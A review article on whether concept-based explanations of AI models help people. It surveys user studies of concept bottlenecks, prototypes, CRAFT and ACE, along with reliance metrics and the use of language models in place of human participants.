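# Do concept-based explanations help people? User studies of concepts, prototypes and bottleneck interventions in decision-making

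## What is a concept explanation, and how can one test whether it helps?

A concept explanation explains an AI model's prediction in terms of properties that people can recognise. For an image classifier, it may name a property, such as "striped wing", or show it by matching part of the photograph to a similar part of an earlier one. Researchers began to build such explanations because a neural network turns pixels into a label through millions of learned numbers, few of which correspond to anything a person would offer as a reason. Saliency maps, a more familiar kind of explanation, highlight the regions of a picture that mattered to the prediction. They can show that a bird's wing mattered, but not whether its colour, stripes or shape made the difference.

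Researchers seldom test whether explanations help people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI (0.7%) included a human study of any kind. These studies differ considerably in what participants saw and what they had to do, so two results about "explanations" may not be comparable.

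### Four explanations of one bird

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a small brown bird "clay-colored sparrow". A participant in an experiment might see any of four things beside that label.

A concept explanation can be a list of named concepts with scores, such as +2 for a striped crown and −1 for a red beak. Researchers run the trained classifier on a "probe" dataset, a separate set of images in which people have labelled the concepts. They then fit a linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from those labels, and the formula's coefficients become the scores. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example from a scene classifier, in which the explanation for the label "bedroom" has 37 weighted concepts, starting with +4.2 for bed and −1.5 for coffee table.

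A related method, TCAV, doesn't need a fully labelled dataset. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) let the analyst define a concept by collecting examples, such as about thirty pictures of striped things. A linear classifier then learns to separate these from random pictures, using the activations (the numbers inside one layer of the network). The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents "striped". If v is that direction and h(a) is the network's score for a class given activations a, then an image's sensitivity to the concept is S = ∇h(a)·v. The TCAV score describes a whole class, such as zebras, rather than a single picture, and is the share of the class's images for which S is above zero.

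Scores of this kind depend on the images chosen for the probe dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier twice by the same method, changing only the probe dataset. With one dataset, the top concepts for "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink, while with the other they were plaything and road. Explanations of the same model can therefore inform participants in one experiment and mislead them in another.

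A concept bottleneck model avoids that particular problem because the concepts are part of the computation. In the form that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) set out in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, the prediction is

ŷ = f(g(x)), with ĉ = g(x).

Here x is the photograph, g predicts the concepts ĉ, and f computes the label ŷ from them. Their bird model has 112 yes-or-no concepts for things like wing colour and beak shape, and chooses among 200 species. Because f uses only these concepts, a person can intervene by changing a concept value that looks wrong, and f recomputes the species. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave participants a slider for each concept, running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and the predicted label updated as the slider moved. Somebody must label the concepts for the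 training data. In the bird data those labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the attributes that most of them had, which means that a crow is labelled black-winged even if its wings are out of sight in the photograph.

Prototype explanations use pictures instead of words. The participant sees part of the photograph next to part of a training photograph, with a score for how similar they are. The best-known model of this type is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) presented in *This Looks Like That*. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each bird species, and compares each with every cell of a 7-by-7 grid laid over its internal representation of the photograph. If d is the distance from a prototype to the closest cell, the similarity score is log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant, so the score grows as the distance shrinks. The model predicts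 the species from a weighted sum of all the scores. For one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, a prototype of that species' head scored 3.954, and a prototype of the head of a Brewer's sparrow, a similar bird, scored 1.447. During training, the method replaces each prototype with the nearest real patch from a training image of the same species, so every prototype can be shown as a picture.

The review *This looks like what?* (2025) explains that such models are usually called interpretable because their last step is a simple linear sum that depends only on the prototypes. However, the distance d is measured in the network's internal space, where two patches can be close together without looking alike to a person.

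The last form is a set of unnamed image patches. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) describes a procedure, ACE, that finds such sets for an ordinary trained network. It cuts the images of a class into segments at three resolutions, groups the segments that the network represents similarly, discards the outliers, and gives each group a TCAV score. For police vans, the important groups included tyres and the police logo. For the sparrow, a participant might see a dozen crops of streaked brown back and would have to work out what they have in common.

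Bottleneck and prototype models compute their answers from the concepts or prototypes they display, while concept scores and discovered patches describe a network after the fact and can be wrong about it. When an explanation fails to help people in an experiment, the cause may therefore be its form or how accurately it describes the model.

### What "help" can mean

In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) sorted 97 user studies by whether they measured trust, understanding, usability, or the joint performance of person and AI. A somewhat finer division is useful for concept explanations.

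An explanation may help a participant in several ways. It may help them predict what the model will output for an input, whether or not that output is true, a test that Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call forward simulation. (Some studies report a utility score, which divides accuracy after training with explanations by accuracy after training without them.) It may help them notice that a particular prediction, such as "clay-colored sparrow", is wrong. It may also help them find a flaw that affects many pictures, such as the model's reliance on the bird feeder in the background. It may improve the participant's own final answer, which is what counts if the person and not the model has to name the bird. Studies can also record whether participants say they like the explanation, feel they understand, or trust the model.

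Someone can easily do one of these without being able to do the others. Someone who has learned that the classifier outputs "clay-colored" whenever the crown is striped can predict its output perfectly without knowing whether the label is correct. An ornithologist can reject a wrong label while understanding nothing about the model, but still has 199 other species to choose from. And if a classifier relies on the feeder but is right on nearly every test photograph, finding that flaw helps a participant little on individual cases.

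ACE's concepts did well in two narrow user tests. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to pick the odd one out among six images. The participants were right 99% of the time with the concepts ACE discovered and 97% of the time with concepts humans had labelled. When participants had to describe a group of patches in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. So the patches were coherent and fairly easy to name, but participants did not have to predict the network's output or spot its errors in either test.

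Self-reports are the least safe substitute. Rong and colleagues found that explanations made people feel they understood more, but had mixed effects on tested understanding. In *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), participants rated their understanding of an explanation method at an average of 3.8 after the task, between "fair" and "good". The average fell to 3.5 once they learned how they had scored. Attitudes towards a model predict behaviour to some extent. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of .425 between how far people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendation, but that accounts for only about 18% of the variation. It therefore helps to distinguish overtrust, the belief that a model is more reliable than it is, from what a person does with the model's advice.

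### Agreement is not accuracy

What people do with advice goes under the name of reliance. There is no agreed correct rate of accepting advice, as *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) points out, so researchers define good and bad reliance by whether the advice was right:

- Overreliance = the cases in which the model is wrong and the person follows it, divided by all cases in which the model is wrong.
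- Underreliance = the cases in which the model is right and the person rejects it, divided by all cases in which the model is right.

Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Underreliance is the proportion of correct advice a person rejects, and overreliance is the proportion of wrong advice they follow, so appropriate reliance requires both to be low.

An invented example shows why the two denominators matter. Participants see 100 photographs and decide whether each bird is a clay-colored or a Brewer's sparrow. The model identifies 70 correctly. Because there are only two options, anyone who rejects a wrong answer from the model is right.

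| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, person follows | 56 | 63 |
| Model right, person rejects | 14 | 7 |
| Model wrong, person follows | 9 | 24 |
| Model wrong, person rejects | 21 | 6 |
| Human-model agreement | 65% | 87% |
| Underreliance | 14/70 = 20% | 7/70 = 10% |
| Overreliance | 9/30 = 30% | 24/30 = 80% |
| Accuracy of the final answers | 77% | 69% |

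The explanations made people more willing to accept the model's answer. This led to seven more correct answers in cases where the model was right and fifteen fewer in cases where it was wrong. A researcher who reported only agreement, or only underreliance, would have concluded that the explanations helped.

The gap can be wider than this. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) consider a two-option task in which the model is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time. People's accuracy is 100% if they reject only the wrong answers and 33.3% if they reject only correct ones. Furby and colleagues observed a mild gap with concept bottlenecks, where people and the model came to agree more often but accuracy did not rise significantly.

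The same problem is hidden when a single percentage for appropriate reliance combines how often people follow correct advice with how often they override wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised this percentage by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The explanations made people follow the advice somewhat more, but there was no sign that they helped people tell when to follow it. If a model is right more often than not, following its advice more often is enough to raise the combined score.

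A person who gives the same answer as the model may not have relied on it, so many experiments collect one answer before the advice and another after it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes two measures based on this design. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the model's answer when they began wrong and the model was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they began right and the model was wrong. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) review in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, ten use these newer definitions and ten use the simpler ones above, so reported rates of overreliance do not all have the same denominator.

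Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by how each case turned out. In the right-hand column of the table, for example, participants scored 69% but would have scored 70% by always following the model, which suggests that they followed it too little, yet their overreliance of 80% suggests that they followed it too much. Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as the probability of taking the model's answer when it differs from one's own, and compare that with what an ideal reasoner would do with the same information. They then split the loss into a part due to following the model too much or too little overall and a part due to following it in the wrong cases.

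This second part, which they call discrimination loss, is what an explanation ought to reduce. They also note that an explanation would not change the ideal reasoner's choices, because it contains nothing beyond the input and the recommendation. It can therefore help only by making up for what real people miss. The simple proportions are easier to compare across experiments, but a high overreliance figure alone does not prove that anyone reasoned badly.

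### Compared with what?

The 69% in the table is well above the 50% that guessing would give, so the explained model looks useful by that comparison. If the same people would have scored 68% with no model at all, it looks only marginally useful. The 69% is also just below the 70% that the model scored alone, and well below the 77% scored by the group that saw the model's answers without explanations. All four comparisons are correct, but they answer different questions.

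Beating chance shows that an explanation carries some usable information. In HIVE, Kim and colleagues used two tasks that compare participants' accuracy with chance. In the agreement task, participants see one prediction with its explanation and judge whether the prediction is correct, so guessing yields 50%. In the distinction task, they see four predictions, each with its explanation, and choose the correct one, so guessing yields 25%. The researchers hid the species names to stop participants from relying on their own knowledge. A group without explanations would then have had nothing relevant to look at, so chance is the sensible baseline. Because the names were hidden, however, the results cannot show what explanations add for a user who sees the label anyway.

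To test whether explanations help, a study needs a control group that sees only the model's predictions. Jakubik and colleagues had one, as did Furby and colleagues in their experiment with lay people. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in decision performance between people who had AI help with explanations and people who had it without, though a null result also depends on statistical power, the chance that a study of a given size would detect a real effect. This control cannot separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having any explanation at all. Jakubik and colleagues mention an experiment in which people followed recommendations more often when explanations came with them, including explanations with random content.

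Comparing a human-AI team with the person alone and the model alone shows whether the team is worth having. Guo and colleagues take the better of the two as the minimum that the team should exceed. A team can exceed that minimum because the model's predictions are useful, even if the explanations contribute nothing or, as in the table's left-hand column, are absent.

### Experts, lay people, or nobody

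Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three kinds of evaluation, from most to least realistic. In application-grounded evaluation, experts do their real task or a part of it, as when doctors make diagnoses. In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task, which costs less, allows larger groups and gives the researcher more control. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores the explanation by a formula, such as one that counts how few concepts it uses.

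Most of the evidence comes from the middle level, since the participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Furby and colleagues ran experiments at two levels, one in which 12 participants with expertise in dermatology diagnosed ten images of skin conditions and one in which 104 lay people played blackjack. Only the blackjack study was large enough to include groups without explanations, so the more realistic dermatology study cannot isolate the effect of the explanations.

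Doshi-Velez and Kim consider tests without people appropriate mainly once experiments with people have shown that the formula tracks something useful. The original evidence for concept interventions lacked that support. Koh and colleagues simulated the human with a program that replaced the model's mistaken concept values with the true ones from the dataset, and accuracy rose. The program never supplied a wrong value or changed one that was already correct.

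## Do concept explanations help people predict what a model will do?

Concept explanations have helped people predict the output of an image classifier that relied on a simple, visible feature. With a classifier whose mistakes were harder to account for, people who saw concept explanations did worse than people who saw none. Both results come from a test called forward simulation. A participant first studies some inputs and the model's predictions, with or without explanations, and then predicts the model's output for new inputs. The score is the share of answers that match the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

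### Keeping the answer out of sight

It matters a great deal whether participants can still see an explanation while they answer. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed giving participants an input with its explanation and asking them to predict the model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, object that many explanations then reveal the answer. For example, the prototype explanation of the sparrow showed a much higher similarity score for one species' head than for another's. A participant can guess the model's answer by picking the larger number, without learning anything about which features the model uses. An explanation that only encoded the predicted label would get a perfect score.

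Researchers can keep explanations from giving away the model's output by showing them only in the learning phase, so participants have to work out a rule and apply it to new inputs. They can also leave the explanation in view and ask what the model will do with a changed version of the input, a method Hase and Bansal call counterfactual simulation. For example, a participant might see why the model called a film review positive, then predict the model's output after several words in the review have changed. The explanation describes the original review, so it doesn't contain the output for the changed one.

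Participants can also score well without understanding the model if they know the true labels. If a bird classifier is right 90% of the time, an ornithologist who ignores the explanations and names each bird correctly will match it 90% of the time. The usual remedy is to choose test items so that the model is wrong on half of them, which means someone who always gives the true label scores 50%.

### Saliency maps in three scenarios

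The largest experiment of this kind tested saliency maps, and its results became the standard of comparison for concept explanations. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) collected data from 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They call each participant a "meta-predictor" because the task is to predict the model's output. The analysis covers the 723 people who passed the screening, about 30 for each condition in each scenario.

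Every participant completed three sessions. In each, they studied five pictures with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new pictures without any explanation. The five studied pictures stayed available during the test so that participants didn't have to rely on memory. In the learning phase, some participants also saw one of six kinds of saliency map, while the no-explanation control group saw only the pictures and predictions. Another control group saw maps of what tends to catch the eye in a picture, computed without using the model. If explanations helped only by making people pay more attention, these maps should have helped too.

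The three scenarios differed in what there was to discover:

- Huskies and wolves. The model told the animals apart by the background, such as snow or grass. This is a planted shortcut, an irrelevant feature that researchers deliberately make a model rely on.
- Leaves. The model sorted leaves into two plant families that people cannot easily separate by shape, so participants had to notice details such as veins or leaf edges.
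- Foxes. The model had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Participants had to work out when it would do so.

Colin and colleagues define the utility of an explanation after K studied pictures as

Utility(K) = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x)).

Here f(x) is the model's output for a new picture x, ψ⁽ᴷ⁾ is a participant who studied K pictures with explanations, and ψ⁽⁰⁾ is one who studied the same pictures without them. The overall score combines the three sessions and amounts to one group's average accuracy divided by the other's. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference.

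In the husky scenario, participants who had studied Grad-CAM maps, a common kind of saliency map, predicted the model correctly 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the time in the three sessions, an average of 82.5%. Control participants, who saw no explanations, were correct 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% of the time, an average of 61.6%. Grad-CAM's utility score is the ratio of these averages, 82.5/61.6 = 1.34.

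Utility is a ratio, so its maximum depends on how well people do unaided. Perfect prediction would give 1.62 for the huskies but only 1.33 for the leaves, where the control group averaged 75.2%. A score of 1.15 is therefore more impressive for the leaves than for the huskies, and it helps to read utility scores alongside the accuracies.

Three of the six kinds of map significantly improved predictions for the huskies and three for the leaves, but only SmoothGrad did so for both. The oldest method, which maps how strongly each pixel affects the class score, tied for last of the six for the huskies (1.06) and for first for the leaves (1.13). None of the maps helped with the foxes. The uninformative maps scored 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94, so extra attention doesn't explain the gains.

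A standard automatic measure of how faithful a saliency map is to the model would not have predicted these results. It removes the highlighted pixels and checks how far the class score drops. Colin and colleagues found that maps that did well on this measure were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less. The maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Colin and colleagues therefore suggested that people need to know which features the model uses, as well as where they are in the image. Concept explanations are meant to identify those features.

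### Discovered concepts in the same scenarios

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, put that suggestion to the test. CRAFT is a method that discovers concepts in a trained network without labelled examples. It cuts pictures into crops, records the network's activations for each crop in a matrix A, and looks for two smaller matrices such that

A ≈ UWᵀ, with no negative entries in U or W.

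Each column of W is a direction in the network's internal space that serves as a concept, and U records how strongly each crop expresses each concept. This procedure, called non-negative matrix factorisation, allows no negative values, so it can build each crop only by adding concepts together. CRAFT then varies the strength of each concept at random and measures how much of the resulting variation in the model's output is due to that concept. The participant sees the most important concepts as groups of crops. CRAFT can also map where each concept appears in an individual picture.

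Fel and colleagues repeated the three scenarios with CRAFT, CRAFT's concepts without the maps, and ACE, the older discovery method from the previous section. The table gives average accuracy over the three sessions, with the utility score in brackets.

| Explanation in the learning phase | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Best saliency method in that scenario | 82.5% (1.34) | 85.0% (1.13) | 60.0% (1.00) |
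| ACE | 71.0% (1.15) | 78.6% (1.05) | 47.0% (0.78) |
| CRAFT, concepts without maps | 84.8% (1.38) | 84.6% (1.12) | 52.8% (0.88) |
| CRAFT, concepts with maps | 94.5% (1.53) | 86.1% (1.15) | 52.2% (0.87) |

The husky result is the best evidence that concept explanations can help people predict a model's output. After the second session, participants who had seen CRAFT's concepts and maps predicted it correctly 97.3% of the time. The concepts alone did slightly better than the best saliency maps, and adding the maps raised accuracy by another ten percentage points, so showing which concepts the model uses seems to complement showing where they appear in the image. ACE did much worse than CRAFT's concepts alone, although both methods show groups of image patches. This suggests that how a method finds its concepts can matter as much as whether it uses concepts.

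On the leaves, CRAFT had almost no advantage over saliency maps. CRAFT with maps was about one percentage point ahead of the best saliency method, and CRAFT without maps was slightly behind it. With groups of 24 to 32 people, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The fox results fit poorly with the idea that people were missing the "what". Accuracy in all three concept conditions was lower than in the no-explanation control and with every kind of saliency map. Fel and colleagues say only that no method has yet beaten the baseline there and that more work is needed. With accuracies around 50%, participants may have been guessing, or they may have become better at telling the foxes apart and given the true species, which was the model's answer only half the time. The scores can't distinguish between these possibilities, but in the second case people would have learned about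 foxes from the concepts, and not about the model.

In all three scenarios, the no-explanation and saliency figures in Fel and colleagues' comparison are identical to those Colin and colleagues had published, so Fel and colleagues recruited new participants only for the concept groups. They kept the same procedure, but they did not randomly assign people between concepts and no explanation at the same time, and the eligibility rules differed slightly. These differences are unlikely to account for a 33-point gain on the huskies, but they are a more serious concern for the eight-point loss on the foxes, where the group that saw CRAFT with maps had only 22 members.

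### Prototypes for film reviews and income records

People may also be able to learn a model's behaviour from examples. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on two models. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census-style records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, who together gave 2,166 answers.

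One of the five was a prototype explanation, adapted from image models. Here a prototype is a whole review or record and not a part of a picture. The model scores each class by the new input's similarity to the closest prototype of that class:

score of class c = max over the prototypes p of c of exp(−‖g(x) − p‖²),

where g(x) is the input's position in the network's internal space. The participant sees the closest prototype, the class score, and the words or fields that contributed most to the match. The other explanations were LIME, which lists the five features with the most influence near this input; Anchor, which gives a rule such as "if this word is present, the output is nearly always positive"; a step-by-step path of edits that changes the model's output; and a composite of all four.

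Each participant took the test twice. In the forward version, they studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the output for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual version, they predicted the output for edited inputs, first without explanations of the original inputs and then with them.

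Prototype explanations raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 percentage points, from an average of about 63%. In the forward test, accuracy fell by 2.6 points, a difference well within chance. One edited review shows how a prototype can help. The original called a film mostly bad but with "a funny moment or two", and the edit replaced several words while keeping that phrase. The closest prototype was another lukewarm review with a "but" in the middle, and the explanation marked "but" and "funny" as the words behind the match. The edit kept both words, so a participant could correctly infer that the output would stay positive.

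Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them next to the input. Memory may also have affected the results, because participants could not look back at the examples during the forward test, and some reported trouble remembering what they had learned. Colin and colleagues later kept the examples on screen for this reason.

The prototype result is tentative, however. The 95% confidence interval is about 1 to 18 points for the gain in the counterfactual test and about −12 to 7 points for the change in the forward test. These intervals overlap, so the data don't firmly show that prototypes work better in one test than in the other. The gain was also the only significant result among ten comparisons (five explanations in two kinds of test). Ten independent comparisons would have a 40% chance of producing at least one such result even if no explanation had any effect.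 When Hase and Bansal grouped the answers by type of data instead, the only significant gain was LIME's 11 points on the income records. The composite explanation, which contained all the information in the other four, produced no significant gain in either grouping.

Colin and colleagues also object that everyone in Hase and Bansal's study answered the same questions first without explanations and then with them, so practice may explain some of any improvement. Hase and Bansal attribute the change to the explanations alone, but they had no group that took the test twice without seeing any explanations. In the experiments with huskies, leaves and foxes, by contrast, each person saw only one condition.

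Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The ratings did not predict who would answer correctly, although the data are also compatible with a modest positive relation. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and for income records the range was −2.6 to +5.3. On the income records, participants gave the composite an average rating of 5.1, among the highest, but their accuracy rose by only 0.3 points after they saw it.

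### Language models in place of participants

Experiments with people are slow, and few researchers run them. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one explanation method in one scenario at about $50. That is modest, but the total grows quickly when researchers compare dozens of methods across many models. Several groups have therefore used language models in place of human participants.

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether concept explanations help a language model, the "simulator", predict the output of text classifiers. The classifiers assigned occupations to short biographies, judged film reviews, or identified the emotion in a tweet. The simulator's prompt has three phases. The initial phase describes the task and may list the concepts that matter most for each class. The learning phase adds examples with the classifier's predictions and sometimes the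 concepts behind each one. In the evaluation phase, the simulator predicts the classifier's output for new texts, without explanations. The score is the simulator's accuracy, and half of the texts are ones the classifier got wrong. The main experiment covered 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, explanation method and prompt, and cost about $7.

The concepts came from five ways of splitting up a network's activations, and the simulator received each concept mainly as a list of the words that activated it most. Non-negative matrix factorisation, the technique inside CRAFT, ranked first overall and with each of the three simulators (GPT-4o mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5). Sparse autoencoders (networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few active concepts at a time) and independent component analysis tied for second. Treating single neurons as concepts came fourth, and giving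 no explanation came fifth. Two standard statistical techniques, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, ranked below giving no explanation.

A ranking shows which method wins more often, but not by how much. When the prompts used the real class names, explanations made no clear difference to the accuracy of the simulator, GPT-4o mini. Poché and colleagues suspected that it was classifying the texts itself and ignoring the concepts, so they also ran versions that replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0" for "surgeon". The simulator then had to learn what each label stood for to answer, and explanations clearly raised its accuracy.

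In September 2026, some of the same researchers reported a replication with newer simulators in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026). The methods ranked in broadly the same order, but the researchers found a serious problem with each version of the test.

With real class names, the simulator can solve the classification task itself. On several datasets, simulators matched the classifier more than 70% of the time when they had only a description of the task and the class names, with no examples, predictions or explanations. Always giving the true label would yield 50%, so a simulator that scored 70% also reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors, presumably because some texts mislead both. On one set of film reviews, simulators with only the task description gave the true label more than 90% of the time but matched the classifier in only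 about half the cases, as one would expect if they were judging the reviews instead of predicting the classifier.

Adding concept explanations changed little. They typically raised accuracy by one to three percentage points for three of the four simulators and lowered it for the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. The content of the concepts also seemed to matter little. In one test, the simulator had to distinguish dentists, physicians and surgeons. One method's main concept for dentists contained words like "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another's contained academic words like "Ph.D." and "Faculty", marked as counting against the class. Both methods scored 71.2%. Telling the simulator explicitly to imitate the classifier, even where it disagreed, generally made its predictions worse. Explanations helped most where the labels were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, which is consistent with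 simulators relying on their own judgement when a task is easy. Poché and colleagues note that these results don't prove that the simulators ignored the explanations.

Hiding the class names creates a different shortcut, because an explanation can reveal them. The replication tested this with an empty explanation whose only "concept" for each class was the name of that class. When the names were visible, this was about as good as no explanation, with a difference of 0.2 percentage points. When they were hidden, it was 13.8 points better than no explanation and 2.2 points better than the best real method, the sparse autoencoder. The simulator could learn from it that Class_0 meant "surgeon" and then classify the texts as before. Removing class names from the explanations would not fix this, because words like "scalpel" or "operating theatre" would also reveal the class.

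This also casts doubt on the 2025 ranking, since the methods differed most when the names were hidden. A method may have ranked highly because its words made the classes easy to identify rather than because they described how the classifier worked.

Poché and colleagues recommend testing on more of the classifier's errors, where imitating the model and solving the task require different answers, and choosing new or difficult tasks that a simulator cannot easily solve from prior knowledge. Any test with hidden names should include an explanation that only leaks the label, and a real method ought to beat it. They also advise using several simulators, preferably capable ones, and reporting the size and significance of each effect. Their own simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, so larger models may behave differently.

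### Do simulator scores match human scores?

Poché and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that they have no proof that people would rank the methods in the same order. As evidence that language models can stand in for people, they cite *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), which had seven language models repeat an experiment first run with people. The experiment compared counterfactual explanations ("had this been different, the output would have changed") with causal ones for two apps, one that assessed whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving and one that assessed whether a chemical was safe. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, though how closely depended on the model and on whether it had access to its own earlier answers.

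That is a weak basis for ranking concept explanations. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that the comparison covers only one study, and that reproducing the study's statistical effects doesn't show that several explanations would be ranked correctly. The experiment also included no concept explanations.

Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) made a more direct comparison with *ALMANACS*, a benchmark in which GPT-4 predicts how other language models will answer yes-or-no questions about unusual scenarios. Ten people, each working for 40 hours, made the same kind of predictions for 1,848 prompts. Overall, none of the four kinds of explanation clearly beat the no-explanation control, either for the people or for GPT-4. This agreement may only mean that neither test was sensitive enough to detect an effect. On questions about hiring decisions, some explanations helped the people but not GPT-4. GPT-4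 predicted better than the people on almost every task. Mills and colleagues infer that their benchmark is more likely to miss a real benefit from an explanation than to show a false one.

GPT-4 predicted a model's outputs better when the explanation was informative enough. Mills and colleagues built an artificial model with a known formula and gave GPT-4 a rough verbal description of how it worked. GPT-4's prediction error fell from 0.54 to 0.30, where 0 is perfect, and to 0.16 when the explanation included the formula's weights. The weak results for real explanations are therefore not simply due to GPT-4 being unable to use them.

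That benchmark involved four kinds of explanation, and again none of them used concepts. For concept explanations, the closest match between simulators and people is that non-negative matrix factorisation did well with both, with simulators on ConSim's text classifiers and with people on CRAFT's husky task. But the people saw groups of image crops while the simulators read lists of words, and the simulators did not rank ACE, the only other concept method the people tried.

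## How many concepts can people use, and how specific should they be?

When a list of concepts grows from 8 to 32, people recognise a smaller share of the concepts that appear in a photograph, but the main experiment on this question found no clear drop in how well their answers predicted the model's output. There is less evidence on how specific concepts should be, and most of it concerns whether concepts look coherent or get good ratings.

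Researchers often argue that concept lists should be short because people can keep only a few things in mind at once. Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Concept Models*, cite psychological research on memory to argue that the dozens of concepts in a typical bottleneck model are too many. That argument isn't conclusive, because a list on a screen stays in view, so readers don't have to memorise it. But they do have to check each concept against the picture and work out what the concepts imply together, and both tasks take more work as the list gets longer.

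### Eight, sixteen or thirty-two concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to test the effect of explanation length. Participants saw photographs of places such as shops, towns, homes and hotels, and guessed which of four scene types a classifier had predicted for each. Letters replaced the names of the scene types so that participants could not simply name the place they saw.

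Three groups received formulas that used 8, 16 or 32 concepts in total. They ticked every concept they could see in the photograph, and the interface calculated a score for each scene type from their ticks. The instructions included an example with a photograph that shows a building, sky, a person and a road. The score for "golf course" is

−1.94 (building) + 1.85 (sky) + 1.03 (person) − 0.87 (road) + 3.71 (constant) = 3.78.

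The score for "street" is 5.83, so "street" is the better guess. Instead of concepts, the fourth group saw ten example photographs that the classifier had assigned to each scene type.

| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Photographs per participant | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Share of visible concepts recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
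| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Accuracy at predicting the model | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

Recognition fell by about 15 percentage points between 8 and 32 concepts. Participants also spent less time on each concept as the list grew, about 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32. The 32-concept group saw only five photographs each because Ramaswamy and colleagues found the full set of ten too long and overwhelming. Recognition might have fallen further with all ten.

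The number of concepts may not be the only reason for the drop, because the 32-concept list included items such as "ashcan", "pedestal" and "trade name", which are harder to spot than "sky" or "wall". The recognition score also does not count false alarms, so a participant who ticked every box would have scored 100%.

### Why accuracy stayed flat

Participants missed more concepts when the list was longer, but their accuracy at predicting the model barely changed. One likely reason is that some concepts matter much more than others. In the "bedroom" explanation from the first section, bed has more than twice the weight of any other concept.

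Suppose a photograph shows a bed, a windowpane, a blind, a cushion and a curtain. Leaving out the constant, "bedroom" scores 4.2 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 5.8. Suppose "living room" scores 3.0, whether or not the participant ticks the bed. A participant who overlooks the bed gets 1.6 for "bedroom", so "living room" scores higher. A participant who overlooks the curtain gets 6.1, and the answer stays the same. Both recognised four of the five concepts, but only the first got the wrong class.

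Most concepts in a long list have small weights, like the curtain. The absolute values of the 14 smallest weights in the bedroom explanation add up to 3.3, which is less than the weight of the bed alone. A participant can therefore miss many minor concepts without changing the predicted class.

The accuracy figures are also weak evidence of how people reason with many concepts, because the interface calculated the scores. For the concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues counted the scene type with the highest calculated score as the prediction, whatever the participant chose. Someone reading a printed list of 32 weights would have to combine them unaided, and this experiment did not measure how well people can do that.

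This also complicates the comparison with example photographs, because the 60.0% is how often people's own guesses matched the model, while the concept figures combine people's ticks with a computer's sum. Even with the computer's help, concepts were ahead by at most 4.8 points. Accuracy varied widely within each group (standard deviations were between 22 and 30 points), so a gap this size could easily be due to chance. For the same reason, the experiment could have missed a real difference of several points between 8 and 32 concepts.

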